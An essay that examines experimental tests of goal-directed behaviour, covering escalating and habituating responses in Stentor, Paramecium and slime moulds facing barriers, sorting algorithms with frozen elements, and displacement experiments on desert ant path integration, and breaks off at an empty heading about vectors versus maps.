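Even if a memoryless process describes the last step, that step may not be a decision. Each contraction might tug at the anchor and have a fixed chance of tearing it loose. The share of cells still attached would then fall exponentially, as Dexter and colleagues found, without any cell choosing to leave. One could check this by counting how often contractions unrelated to an irritant, such as those provoked by tapping the dish, end in detachment. If they do so about as often as contractions provoked by beads, detachment probably depends on how well the anchor holds rather than on a decision.

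### Whether the cell "changes its mind"

Dexter and colleagues call the behaviour sequential decision-making, meaning that the cell "changes its mind" about which response to give when similar stimulation is repeated. In *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, Wallace Marshall, a cell biologist who was not one of the authors, told Williams that the cell has several possible responses and chooses among them in a defined order. A later review, *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, describes the experiments as demonstrating "sequential logic".

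The claim that the pulse alone does not determine the response is well supported. Dexter and colleagues once hit two cells with the same pulse, and both contracted but only one detached. They also considered whether they had unknowingly cued the cells, but thought this implausible because they would have had to learn, without noticing, how to elicit the sequence they were looking for. That is a fair answer for cues that look deliberate, but it doesn't cover the timing of the pulses, which depended on how each cell was behaving.

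The phrase "changes its mind" suggests that the cell gives up one response because it has not worked. The last step does not support this reading, since in the authors' fit the cell's behavior at that step does not depend on how many contractions have already failed. The evidence has to come from the earlier steps, where the counts show at most that milder responses tend to come before stronger ones, an order that growing irritation would also produce.

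Observing whether the sequence stops when a response succeeds would separate the two accounts. Jennings said that it did, without giving numbers. The 2019 experiments were not designed to test this. Of the 44 cells that detached, 26 did so after a single pulse, so the experimenters did not repeat the obstacle for most of them. Beads may have lingered near the mouth, which would mean that bending had failed, but the experimenters did not score the videos for that. They followed three cells after detachment. All three contracted again, and one detached again, although Dexter and colleagues say that they gave these cells no further pulse. Perhaps some azide was still acting on them. The sequence may also continue for a while once it has started, whether or not the irritant is still there.

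A direct test would use pairs of cells. The experimenter sends a steady stream of beads to both and shuts off both streams as soon as the first cell bends. The first cell's bending therefore always stops the beads, while the second cell receives the same beads but its own bending usually has no effect on them. If only the dose matters, the two cells should be equally likely to contract when the beads return, but if the failure of bending matters, the second should contract sooner. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on *Stentor*. For now, escalation in *S. roeseli* is good evidence that the cell has several responses with some ordering among them, but only weak evidence that it keeps trying until one of them works.

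### Habituation, where the cell stops responding

Jennings also described the opposite pattern, in which a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus fades. This is now called *habituation*. When he aimed a fine jet of water at a resting *Stentor*, the cell contracted "like a flash". It stretched out again after about half a minute, and when he repeated the jet it did nothing. Jennings gave good reasons for thinking that the cell was not just tired. One contraction is unlikely to exhaust a cell, and stronger stimuli could make a cell contract every time for an hour or more. Cells that had stopped contracting when he touched them with a glass rod still bent away from it, so they could still sense it.

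Stentor's responses to repeated carmine get stronger, while its responses to harmless jets and touches get weaker. The weakening is a problem for the candidate end "be rid of any disturbance", because the habituated cell lets the disturbance go on. "Keep feeding" fits better. A contracted cell can't feed, so ignoring a harmless jet protects its feeding, and leaving a cloud of carmine restores it. To test this candidate, an experimenter would have to measure how much each stimulus interferes with feeding and predict from that which ones the cell will come to ignore.

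Most recent work on habituation uses *S. coeruleus*, the species Reynierse and Walsh used without success. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), a Harvard team used a small electric piston to tap a dish of anchored cells from below. Each cell received 60 taps at intervals of one to three minutes, rested for one to five hours, and then received 60 more. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, a typical cell's chance of contracting halved after about 11 taps in the first series and after about a third fewer in the second.

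One reviewer had long suspected that faster relearning of this kind was only incomplete recovery, and the cells' first responses after an hour's rest were still below their original level. The Harvard team therefore compared how fast the response faded in the two series when the cells were responding at the same level. Incomplete recovery alone would make these rates equal, but they differed, and the reviewer called the result very strong. The team has not yet revised the paper, but plans to make its claims about how the faster learning wears off less definite.

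The same data show why a smooth group curve is a poor guide to single cells. The average response to taps a minute apart fades gradually, but fits to individual cells show abrupt drops at a different point for each cell. The exponential curve that supports the coin toss is also a group curve, so the same caution applies to it.

The Harvard team also cites an experiment by David Wood, published in 1969, which found that habituation depends on the number and pattern of taps, not on the number of contractions. Escalation, by contrast, would count as rerouting only if it depended on how the cell's own responses turned out. The tapping experiments can't test this because the team analysed only cells that stayed anchored throughout, which excluded any cell that responded to the taps by leaving.

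Biologists have begun to work out what changes inside the cell. Rajan, Albright, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, impaired the cells' production of new proteins with two drugs. Such drugs tend to hinder lasting memories from forming in animals, but they made these cells habituate faster. UCSF's own summary, *No Brain Required* (2026), likens the cell's molecular machinery to that of neurons. According to Gadye (2026), in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, the cell seems to store the memory by tagging proteins it already has. Stopping the production of new ones may have freed resources for this, but that explanation for the faster habituation is a guess.

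A preprint by Doan, Samuel Gershman and colleagues returns to Reynierse and Walsh's attempt to teach a *Stentor* that one event signals another. According to the science news site Refractor, the researchers gave the cells a weak tap and then a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After the first ten pairs the cells were contracting to the weak tap, but they did so less and less as the pairs continued. Gershman takes this as a sign that single cells can carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms". The work has not yet been peer reviewed, and earlier claims that ciliates learn by association repeatedly failed to replicate. Strong taps might instead make a cell more likely to contract to any tap for a while. Giving other cells the same taps unpaired would test this. If the pairing matters, a *Stentor* can contract in response to a signal before the strong tap arrives,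 which neither habituation nor escalation requires.

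## Blocking the route in single cells, slime moulds and sorting algorithms

A barrier test puts a wall between the subject and its goal, so that the direct route fails and a longer one works. Jennings's *Stentor* could bend, contract or leave a cloud of carmine, but he did not put a wall between the cell and something it was trying to reach. The longer route should first lead away from the goal, as it does for the frog that swims down from the top of the jar. A subject that only ever moves closer to the goal will then stay pressed against the wall, like James's filings. If the wall is merely slanted, the subject can slide along it and arrive without a detour.

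The experimenter also runs the set-up without the obstacle. This control shows whether the subject goes to the goal when nothing stops it. If it doesn't, a failure at the barrier may only reflect weak attraction. The control also shows how often the subject wanders off when there is no barrier, because backing away from a barrier means little if the subject backs away just as often without one.

The barrier should block the subject's path but not the signals it uses to sense the goal. Otherwise, the subject may wander only because it can no longer sense the goal.

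### A Paramecium that cannot turn round

When a *Paramecium* bumps into something, it briefly swims backward, turns, and sets off in a new direction. Biologists call this the avoiding reaction. In *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming*, Kunita, Kuroda and colleagues (2014) put single cells in glass tubes too narrow for them to turn. The tubes were 40 to 50 millimetres long and 0.08 millimetres across, about twice the width of the cell. The researchers laid each tube flat and sealed both ends with mineral oil.

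After its first collisions with the end, a cell typically swam back 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres for two to five seconds, then swam forward into the end again. In 13 of 15 cells, the backward swims lengthened as the collisions continued, until some covered 3 to 4 millimetres and lasted up to 15 seconds. The distances fell into two separate clusters, so the long swims don't seem to be extreme cases of the short ones. Kunita and colleagues regard them as a new behaviour that might get a cell out of a narrow space.

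It could not have got a cell out of this tube, because both ends were closed and even the long swims covered at most a tenth of its length. Since the direct route fails and there is no working detour, the experiment can show how behaviour changes after repeated failure, as the *Stentor* trials did, but it can't show rerouting.

Earlier researchers had stood a tube upright in water, with the top closed and the bottom open, and found that *Paramecium* and *Stentor* escaped sooner with practice. Some of the researchers called this learning. According to Kunita and colleagues, D. J. Hinkle and D. C. Wood objected in 1994 that *Stentor* also gathered at the bottom when the opening was at the top. The cells may just prefer the lower ends of tubes. Any barrier test in which the exit has always been in the same place is open to this objection, and moving the exit is an easy way to address it.

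### What is left of the goal once the mechanism is known

Kunita and colleagues explain the long swims by the cell's electrical properties. A collision opens channels that let calcium into the cell, and the calcium reverses the beat of the cilia, so the cell swims backward for as long as the calcium current flows. An existing model of the *Paramecium* membrane already covered the short swims. Kunita and colleagues added the assumption that a collision switches some of the calcium channels into a mode in which they close slowly. The share of channels in the slow mode, P, then changes as

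P(t) = (P_i + ΔP) × e^(−(t − t_i)/τ)

where t_i is the moment the latest collision ended, P_i is the share left over from earlier collisions, ΔP is what a collision adds, and τ sets how fast the share decays. If the cell hits the end again before P has died away, P starts from a higher level, the calcium flows for longer and the cell swims further back. In the simulations, the calcium current lasted longer with each collision and then levelled off, much as the real swims did.

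The model fits the cells less well than this suggests. The real long swims got shorter as the experimenters added potassium to the water, though they tested only three cells at most concentrations. When Kunita and colleagues used the cut-off for the calcium current that they took from measurements, the simulated current instead lasted longest at a middle concentration. It matched the cells only with a higher cut-off. The paper gives τ as 700 without a unit. The model's other units imply milliseconds, which would leave only about 1 per cent of P after three seconds. Real collisions can hardly have been less than three seconds apart, since the earliest backward swims alone took two to five seconds, so almost no P would have built up. A membrane could lengthen the swims in the way the model describes, but the paper does not yet show that this cell's membrane does so.

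Even if the mechanism is right, that wouldn't by itself rule out a goal, because thermostats and frogs have mechanisms too. What the mechanism responds to matters more. P depends on how many collisions there have been and how recent they were. Nothing in the model depends on where the exit is or whether the last swim brought the cell closer to it.

This suggests a test that Kunita and colleagues did not run. The model predicts that a freely swimming *Paramecium*, tapped on the front as often as the trapped cells hit the glass, would make the same long swims, though it would have nothing to escape from. If it did, "get out of the tube" would be a poor description of the goal, but "stop bumping into things" might still fit, since long swims delay the next collision. If only trapped cells made long swims, the model would be missing something, and the case for a goal would be stronger.

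A newer model shows that the avoiding reaction can steer cells around obstacles and gather them in one place without any sense of direction. Elices, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium, the “swimming neuron”*, fitted the cell's electrical activity and its swimming together, then simulated cells in various surroundings. The cells avoided obstacles and collected in patches of an attractive stimulus. They entered a patch by chance and gave an avoiding reaction when they reached its edge from inside, so more and more of them ended up there. How far a simulated cell turns depends on the strength of the stimulus and on which way its mouth groove happens to be facing, neither of which indicates where the patch is. An observer who saw only the final crowd could easily think that the cells had headed for the patch.

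### A slime mould in a U-shaped trap

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that spreads over a surface in search of food and leaves a trail of slime. Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, tested it with a barrier it could get around. They borrowed the design from robotics, where U-shaped obstacles tend to trap robots that steer only by what they sense at the moment.

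The obstacle was a U-shaped piece of dry acetate laid on agar jelly in a dish 8.6 centimetres wide. Its base was 5.2 centimetres long and its arms were 3.5 centimetres long. The slime mould started on the open side, and a well of glucose solution lay beyond the base. The glucose spread through the agar under the acetate and drew the slime mould into the trap. The slime mould would not cross the dry acetate, so it had to move away from the glucose to get out. A camera photographed the dish every five minutes for up to 120 hours.

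In half the dishes, Reid and colleagues had coated the whole surface with slime by letting another slime mould of the same stock crawl over it for two days. They had already found that *Physarum* avoids slime. In a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms, 39 of 40 slime moulds chose the clean arm over the slimed one, and slime moulds showed no preference when both arms were slimed. On a coated dish, a slime mould can't use its own trail to tell where it has been.

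| Reached the glucose | Clean agar | Agar coated with slime |
|---|---|---|
| With the trap | 23 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Without the trap | 12 of 13 | 15 of 16 |

The bottom row rules out the simplest explanations, that the coating hid the glucose or slowed the slime moulds down. The coating made a difference only when there was a trap to escape. In the trap, slime moulds on coated agar spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered as those on uncoated agar.

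An organism can avoid ground it has already covered without leaving a trail. *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions*, a later paper by Reid, Beekman and colleagues, mentions systematic search and remembering the places visited as other ways to do it. The coated dishes show that any such abilities *Physarum* has are not enough to get most individuals out of the trap. Eight did get out, perhaps by luck or with some help from inside the cell. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of *Physarum* research, describes recent work in which the tubes of the slime mould's network thicken near food, which could record where the food was.

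The review defines memory as the means by which information is stored and retrieved, so a trail of slime counts, as does a computer's disk. Because the trail stores information outside the cell, *Physarum* needs no map of the trap or record of its own movements inside the cell. It can follow the glucose, avoid the slime, and leave a dead end because slime has filled it.

The glucose may not be needed for the escape, because avoiding slime would push a slime mould out of the trap even if there were nothing beyond it. On clean agar the paths to the well came close to the shortest length that Reid and colleagues had predicted for a slime mould that first enters the trap, which suggests that the glucose guided the later part of the journey. A trap with plain water in the well would test whether the glucose contributes to the escape, but the paper doesn't describe one.

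### Sorting algorithms with frozen elements

A living cell may always be steered by some undiscovered mechanism, but a computer program's rules are fully known, so running a barrier test on a program partly checks the test itself. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, ran one on three standard methods for sorting a list of numbers. They made each number an element that followed its own rule, instead of having one program move all the numbers. In their bubble sort, an element swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. In their selection sort, an element can swap with a distant one. Its target is at first the leftmost position, and shifts one place to the right when the number there is smaller than its own.

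Zhang and colleagues froze one, two or three elements of the list as obstacles. Some frozen elements could not start a swap but could still take part in one, and others could not move at all. They then looked for what they call delayed gratification, in which the list becomes less orderly for a time and more orderly later. They measured order by "Sortedness", the percentage of elements larger than their left neighbour (the first element counts automatically). To score delayed gratification, they subtracted the dip in Sortedness from the rise that followed it, then divided the result by the dip.

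All the methods scored above zero, including the ordinary textbook versions. A random walker would also retreat sometimes, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the lists retreated more when more elements were frozen. For bubble sort, the score rose from 0.24 with nothing frozen to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three frozen elements. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour of bubble and insertion sort context-sensitive, and say that the lists go around a frozen element much as James's Romeo goes around a wall. They find this remarkable because the code has no instruction for dealing with a stuck element and never checks whether a move has worked.

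The trouble is in how they measure the distance to the goal. Here is a bubble sort of four numbers with nothing frozen.

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, which gives a delayed-gratification score of 1. But if we instead count the pairs of numbers in the wrong order, the list gets closer to its goal with every swap. This is true of every run of bubble or insertion sort, with or without frozen elements, because these algorithms only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap removes exactly one wrong pair. The slime mould physically moves away from the glucose, but whether a list moves away from its goal depends on the measure the experimenter chooses.

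The final results also fit badly with the idea of a detour. When elements could not move at all, bubble sort ended with an average of 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37 breaks in the order for one, two and three frozen elements. Selection sort ended with 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91. One break per frozen element is about the best that any method could do, because an element stuck in the wrong place has to break the order somewhere. Selection sort can reach across the obstacle. Bubble sort can't, since its elements move only one place at a time, so the frozen element divides the list into two parts that sort themselves separately, and that usually leaves a break on each side of it. The method that got past these obstacles almost perfectly is the one that showed no clear increase in delayed gratification, and bubble sort, which showed an increase, did worst. (When others could move the frozen elements, bubble sort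 did best, but such an element is hardly a wall.)

Critics can reply that any robust procedure would pass a test like this. If a procedure has many parts and each keeps doing what it can, it will usually get most of the job done when one part sticks. Zhang and colleagues would not be much troubled by this, because they count as a goal any end state that a system can still reach to some extent despite obstacles, which would include a marble coming to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

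Zhang and colleagues describe their rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", but each element compares itself with another before it moves, and in bubble sort it stops when its neighbours are in order. Blocking the comparisons would stop the sorting, so the list passes the step of Powers's test that the marble fails. It's reasonable to say that a bubble sort controls the order of neighbouring numbers, which is a more modest goal than the one Zhang and colleagues propose. But nothing in the code finds a way around an obstacle, and the scores don't show that the list finds one.

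### Wandering round an obstacle and steering round it

A subject can escape a trap by trial and error, by following a gradient so imprecisely that it sometimes drifts backwards, or by taking a detour because it leads to the goal. All three sometimes succeed, so success alone doesn't show which one the subject used. Escape time is more informative, especially when the experimenter makes the trap deeper.

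Take a blind alley with the goal just behind its closed end. The subject starts at that end and must go back *d* steps to get out. On each move it steps towards the goal with probability *p* and away from it otherwise, and a step into the wall gets it nowhere. If *p* is one half, the subject is wandering, and it needs *d*(*d* + 1) moves on average to get out. If *p* is higher, it is following a gradient with noise. Writing *r* for *p*/(1 − *p*), the average is then

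[*r*(*r*^*d* − 1)/(*r* − 1) − *d*] / [(1 − *p*)(*r* − 1)]

| Subject | Alley 5 steps deep | Alley 10 steps deep |
|---|---|---|
| Wanders (*p* = 0.5) | 30 moves | 110 moves |
| Follows the gradient with noise (*p* = 0.6) | 74 moves | 800 moves |
| Walks straight out | 5 moves | 10 moves |

Doubling the trap's depth roughly doubles the escape time of a subject that walks straight out, nearly quadruples a wanderer's, and multiplies the noisy gradient-follower's by almost eleven. Real subjects don't move in single steps along a line, so the exact numbers won't apply to them, but their escape times should still grow at different rates. An experimenter who tries only a shallow trap may see all three get out and learn very little.

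Removing the goal also separates them. The noisy gradient-follower gets out sooner without the attraction, in 30 moves instead of 74, because the goal was holding it in the trap. The wanderer takes as long as before. A subject that was backing out to reach the goal should no longer have a reason to do so, unless it also dislikes the trap. Moving the exit also helps distinguish them, if the subject can sense where the exit is or has had a chance to learn it. A steered detour should then start in the new direction, while a wanderer's first move should be unrelated to it.

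In the simulations of Elices and colleagues, *Paramecium* is a wanderer whose moves depend on what it has just bumped into. *Physarum* is harder to classify. It follows a gradient, but its escape doesn't depend on noise, because the slime that drives it out builds up the longer it stays in the trap. It probably steers to the glucose once it is clear of the arms, but nobody has shown that it steers on the way out. Desert ants forced into a detour are better subjects for testing this kind of steering, because an ant heading home can't follow a smell gradient from a distant nest. Testing it in *Physarum* would take two more sets of dishes, one with water in the well and one with longer arms on the trap.

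## Moving the subject in experiments on desert ants

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search the salt pans of Tunisia for dead insects, sometimes more than a hundred metres from the nest. They wander on the way out and come back in a nearly straight line. The nest is a small hole in flat ground with hardly any landmarks, and from that far away an ant can neither see nor smell it, so it must be using something it recorded on the way. Experimenters have learned much about what the ant records from *displacement tests*, in which they move the subject, or the thing it is heading for, so that each candidate end would lead the subject to a different place.

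### Adding up the outward journey

The ant navigates by *path integration*. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes this as keeping a running record of direction and distance from the start of a journey, using cues from one's own movement. The ant gets its direction mostly from the sky, including the pattern of polarised light, and its distance mostly from its steps. The result is a *home vector*, which gives the direction and distance from the ant to the nest.

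Suppose an ant walks 12 metres east and then 5 metres north. If east and north count as positive, the two legs add up to

(12, 0) + (0, 5) = (12, 5)

and the home vector is (−12, −5), or 12 metres west and 5 metres south. Its length is √(144 + 25) = 13 metres, and it points about 23 degrees south of west. The ant can walk 13 metres straight home instead of retracing 17. Each step home shortens the vector, and after 13 metres nothing is left of it. A winding search works the same way with more legs.

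Müller and Wehner, in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, controlled the shape of the ants' outward journeys and found that real ants use a simple approximation to this sum, which gives small but systematic errors. After an L-shaped journey like the one above, an ant sets off slightly to one side of the nest. An experimenter who expected an exact sum might think the ant was heading for something else, so most of the tests below use straight outward journeys.

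### Carrying an ant to strange ground

In the basic displacement test, the experimenter picks up an ant that has just found food and releases it somewhere it has never been. *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants* (Collett, Collett and Wehner, 1999) reports a test of 21 ants that had been trained to walk to food along a 15-metre channel and were then released on open ground about 70 metres away. The ants ran parallel to the channel, in the direction that would have taken them home if nobody had moved them. After 11 metres on average, they began to search for the nest.

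An ant following a signal from the nest would have turned towards the real nest, and one relying on familiar landmarks would have had none to follow. Cheung, Hiby and Narendra (2012), in *Ant Navigation*, call this kind of displacement the most conclusive evidence that an animal integrates its path.

The direction of the run is easier to interpret than where it ends. Cheung and colleagues report that ants from the bare ground of North Africa run nearly 90 per cent of the home vector before they start searching. An Australian desert ant, *Melophorus bagoti*, runs about 40 per cent, and ants in the dense vegetation of French Guiana run only about 50 centimetres. If the goal were the place where the search begins, the Australian ants would be aiming at a spot less than halfway home. But ants run the whole distance when they travel both out and back in plain channels, so they have the full vector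 available.

Cheung and colleagues show mathematically why stopping early can be sensible. An ant that has strayed sideways off a straight, familiar route to its nest can get home once it reaches any point on that route. If it starts its search level with the nest, the far end of the route is a whole route-length further along, but if it starts level with the midpoint, no part of the route is more than half a length along. Whatever search pattern the ant uses, starting from the midpoint minimizes both the expected and the greatest possible effort of finding the route, provided that more distant points take more effort to find. So two ants could have the same goal and stop in different places because one lives among more landmarks.

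### Blocking the way home and changing the legs

In *How desert ants cope with enforced detours on their way home* (1992), Schmidt, Collett and Dillier combined displacement with a barrier. They trained ants to a feeder 25 metres from the nest, carried each ant to a test area as it started home, and put a wide barrier across its path, 2 or 12 metres from the release point.

If the nest is due west and an ant has to walk 5 metres north to clear the barrier, the direction it should take afterwards depends on how far it had already walked. If it walked 12 metres before reaching the barrier, it has 13 metres west and 5 metres south left to go, so it should set off 21 degrees south of west. If it walked only 2 metres, it should set off 12 degrees south of west. An ant that resumed its old compass direction would go due west in both cases. Schmidt and colleagues found that, after the detour, the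 ants' direction closely matched the one predicted by an accurately updated home vector. This is better evidence of steering than the slime mould gave in its trap, because an ant that wandered clear of the barrier would have had no reason to set off at the right angle. It doesn't show how the ant chose its way along the barrier, since its home vector pointed more or less into the barrier the whole time.

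The ants had passed James's test, because they reached the same place by another route, but that place was a patch of ground in a test area, with no nest on it.

Researchers have also changed the means of travel. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to food and caught them at the feeder. They then glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts, cut other ants' legs off at mid-shin, and let all of them walk home in a longer channel. Each figure in the table is the median distance at which 25 ants centred their search for the nest.

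| Legs | Changed at the feeder, before the walk home | Changed before both the outward and homeward walks |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal (for comparison) | 10.20 m | |

This is what one would expect if ants measure distance by adding up their strides. The same number of strides takes an ant further on stilts than on normal legs, but the difference cancels out if the ant also walked to the food on stilts. The size of the overshoot is harder to explain. In a separate set of ants, stilts lengthened the stride by only about 14 per cent, which would take an ant to about 11.6 metres instead of the observed 15.3. The researchers explained most of this gap by assuming that ants on stilts walked at 0.48 metres a second, which would lengthen their strides further, although the ones they had timed averaged 0.29. A later analysis, which compared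 strides at equal stepping rates, fitted the data better.

A rival idea is that the ant measures time instead of strides. The stilt experiment can rule this out, but the stump experiment can't. Ants on stilts walked slightly more slowly than normal ants, so they would have stopped a little before 10 metres if they measured time. Ants on stumps walked at less than half the normal speed, so they would have stopped short whether they measured time or strides.

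James expected an intelligent agent to change its actions to keep the result the same. The ants on stilts did nearly the reverse. They apparently took about as many strides as usual and ended up 5 metres beyond where the nest would have been. In Powers's terms, the ant controls distance as its legs measure it, and the stilts changed how the legs measured distance as well as how the ant travelled. The overshoot is no more evidence against a goal than a driver missing a turning because of a faulty odometer. But it does suggest that the ant steers by a quantity that normally matches its distance from the nest.

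### Releasing an ant at its own nest

The ant's end might be to reach the nest, or it might be to run its home vector down to zero. Every ordinary trip home does both, just as a game-playing AI agent reached both the coin and the end of the level until researchers moved the coin. The table shows what each end predicts for the ant that walked 12 metres east and 5 metres north, assuming that being carried does not change the vector, as the basic test indicates.

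| What the experimenter does | If the end is to reach the nest | If the end is to run down the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the ant from the food to strange ground | Runs 13 m in the usual homeward direction | The same |
| Carries the ant from the food to the nest entrance | Goes in | Runs 13 m past it, away from the food |
| Lets landmarks guide the ant home three times, carrying it back to the feeder in between, then releases it where there are no landmarks | Runs 13 m in the usual homeward direction | Runs 26 m in the opposite direction |

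The basic test can't separate the two, because an ant that wanted to reach its nest and didn't know it had been moved would also run 13 metres. Voegeli and colleagues write that ants carried from the food to the nest entrance do not go in, although the smell, the nearby landmarks and the nestmates running in and out are all as usual. They hurry off in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. In the original experiment, the feeder was 8 metres from the nest and the experimenters released 15 ants within 2 centimetres of the entrance. None went straight in, and the one that stumbled into the hole came straight back out. On average, the ants began searching for the nest 8.1 metres away from it.

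In case the ants hadn't had time to recognise the nest, the experimenters shut 20 others in small mesh-ended cages in the entrance hole for five minutes, in the dark, where they could touch their nestmates and the walls. Only four then walked into the nest, and the other 16 ran off as before. The experimenters also forced 20 ants right inside the nest. Within six hours, 17 of these came out again and set off towards the food like normal foragers. Apparently the vector goes back to zero only when the ant is inside the nest.

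The table's last row follows *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis* (Andel and Wehner, 2004), in which the experimenters made ants repeat a familiar landmark route from feeder to nest. The first run home brings the example ant's vector to zero. The second takes it 13 metres beyond zero, so that it points 13 metres back towards the feeder, and the third takes it 26 metres beyond. When the experimenters then put their ants in a long channel without the landmarks, the ants ran in the direction away from the nest.

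Andel and Wehner concluded that the ants don't use cartographic information, such as that the nest is always south of the feeder. The final run alone doesn't establish this, because an ant that had an excellent map but could locate itself on it only by path integration would also have placed itself beyond the nest and run back. The stronger evidence comes from earlier, when the ants repeatedly passed landmarks that they recognised well enough to follow. An ant with a map could have used these landmarks to correct its estimate of its position, but the ants' vector kept growing in the wrong direction.

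Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in *Running paths to nowhere*, repeated the procedure with Australian *Melophorus* ants and left the landmarks in place. The more often the ants ran the route without getting into the nest, the more they swerved from side to side and stopped to look around. Eventually they turned and ran the other way. Catching ants nine times during a single trip had no such effect, so handling was not the main cause. The growing vector was part of the cause, since ants swerved and stopped less when they started with a vector three times as long, which came into conflict with the landmarks later.

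Running down the vector was only part of the cause. Some ants repeated just one section of the route four times, and when Wystrach and colleagues then let them walk the whole route, they were most disturbed on the section they had repeated. This was still true 24 hours later. The ants had apparently come to rely less on the particular views that had failed to lead them home. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the change, because ants that walk the same route day after day and get into the nest keep following it. Whether an ant gets into the nest thus affects how it navigates on later trips.

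### After the vector reaches zero

Once the vector reaches zero, the ant searches in widening loops that keep returning to the spot where it expected the nest. Each loop builds the vector up again, and the search ends when the ant gets into a nest. If the ant's only goal were to bring the vector to zero, it should stop there. So running the vector down describes the journey home well, but not the search that follows.

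The nest gives off a plume of carbon dioxide, which an ant close to home will follow upwind to the entrance. In *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026) tested when ants do this. They trained ants to visit a feeder 12 metres from the nest, let them walk part or all of the way home on remote ground, and released them half a metre downwind of a nest.

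| State of the ant | Nest | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m of its home vector left | Its own | Over 90% ignored the plume |
| Home vector run off completely | Its own | 97% followed the plume |
| Home vector run off, then a search that took it 10 m away again | Its own | 70% followed the plume in |
| Home vector run off, then a search that took it 10 m away again | A foreign nest | A third went in |

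In the top and third rows, the ant was 10 metres from where it expected the nest, but it behaved in opposite ways. Spehr and colleagues conclude that a vector left over from foraging suppresses plume following, but a vector built up while searching does not. They don't know whether the ant keeps two vectors or one vector whose effect depends on the situation. The arrangement makes sense because every nest of this species gives off carbon dioxide and residents attack strangers. Residents immediately attacked the ants that entered the foreign nest.

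The searching ants had been outside for longer, so Spehr and colleagues also took ants that still had 10 metres of vector left and kept them in the sun for 10, 60 or 120 minutes. Between 76 and 80 per cent still ignored their own nest's plume. Twelve ants died during the 60 minutes and fourteen during the 120 minutes, so the survivors may have been the ants that heat affected least. The 10-minute group doesn't have this problem, and 10 minutes was about as long as a search took.

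The ants that ran past their own nest entrance may still have been trying to reach the nest, relying on the vector to judge which hole was the right one. Similarly, a man who is sure that his house is number 40 will walk past number 20 on his way home, even if the doors look the same. This more generous reading differs from the first on whether evidence can change the ant's course. Five minutes among nestmates in the entrance hole did not change it, though that should have been strong evidence for an ant estimating where its nest was. A simple rule could explain most of these results without any such estimate: follow the vector until it reaches zero, and from then on accept a nest plume anywhere. The rule would need an addition to explain why most ants at the foreign nest turned away after finding the entrance.

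### A new route between two feeders

Ants can also aim at food. Collett and colleagues trained ants to walk through a 15-metre channel from nest to feeder, then shortened the channel and turned it through 38 degrees. When the ants came out, they changed course at once and headed for where the feeder had been, with a small error. They had never approached the feeder from that side, so they had not merely learned a direction to walk in.

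Voegeli and colleagues asked whether an ant that knows two feeders can go from one to the other by a route it has never taken. They used channels that hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. Feeder A was 4.5 metres from the nest. Feeder B was 5.7 metres from the nest, in a channel at 45 degrees to the channel to A, so the feeders were 4.1 metres apart. Each ant made four runs to A, four to B and two more to A. For the test, the experimenters removed the feeders and opened a new channel that crossed the channel to A at the feeder's position and led towards B in one direction and away from it in the other. The ant found no food, entered the new channel and ran back and forth, and the experimenters recorded where it turned round.

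Of the 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side. Without a preference, the expected number is 30, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so 40 is about 2.6 standard deviations above chance. Another 17 ants, trained only to A, split 8 to 9, but this control is weak because the group is so small. A better control is that B was on the left for about half of the 60 ants and on the right for the rest. Almost the same share of each group turned towards B (21 of 31 and 19 of 29), so a preference for one end of the channel could not explain the result.

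A third of the ants did turn the wrong way first, and the channel left them only two directions. Their later searches are more convincing. A narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day and the direction of the channel. Voegeli and colleagues used earlier measurements of this distortion to calculate how far away B should have seemed to each ant, which ranged from 2.3 to 5.7 metres. The ants' searches peaked nearer to these calculated positions than to B's true position, whether B should have seemed too close or too far. An ant using a smell or a hidden landmark would have had no reason to make these mistakes.

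Voegeli and colleagues propose that the ant stores a vector for each feeder. When A turns out to be empty, the ant's expectation of food there falls until the vector for B outweighs the one for A, and it then walks until its current position vector matches the stored one. With the nest at (0, 0) and A straight ahead of it at (0, 4.5), B is at about (4.0, 4.0). The difference is

(4.0, 4.0) − (0, 4.5) = (4.0, −0.5)

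so the ant should go 4 metres across and half a metre back towards the nest. Nowhere does it need to have stored the relation between A and B.

Alternatively, the ant may subtract the stored vector for A from the stored vector for B and follow the resulting vector. Researchers preferred this explanation for the results of a 2024 experiment on walking bumblebees. The two accounts predict different endpoints if the ant wanders a metre from A before giving up there. It would still reach B if it compared the stored vector for B with its current position, but would end up a metre away if it followed the difference between the two stored vectors.

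### Vectors or a map

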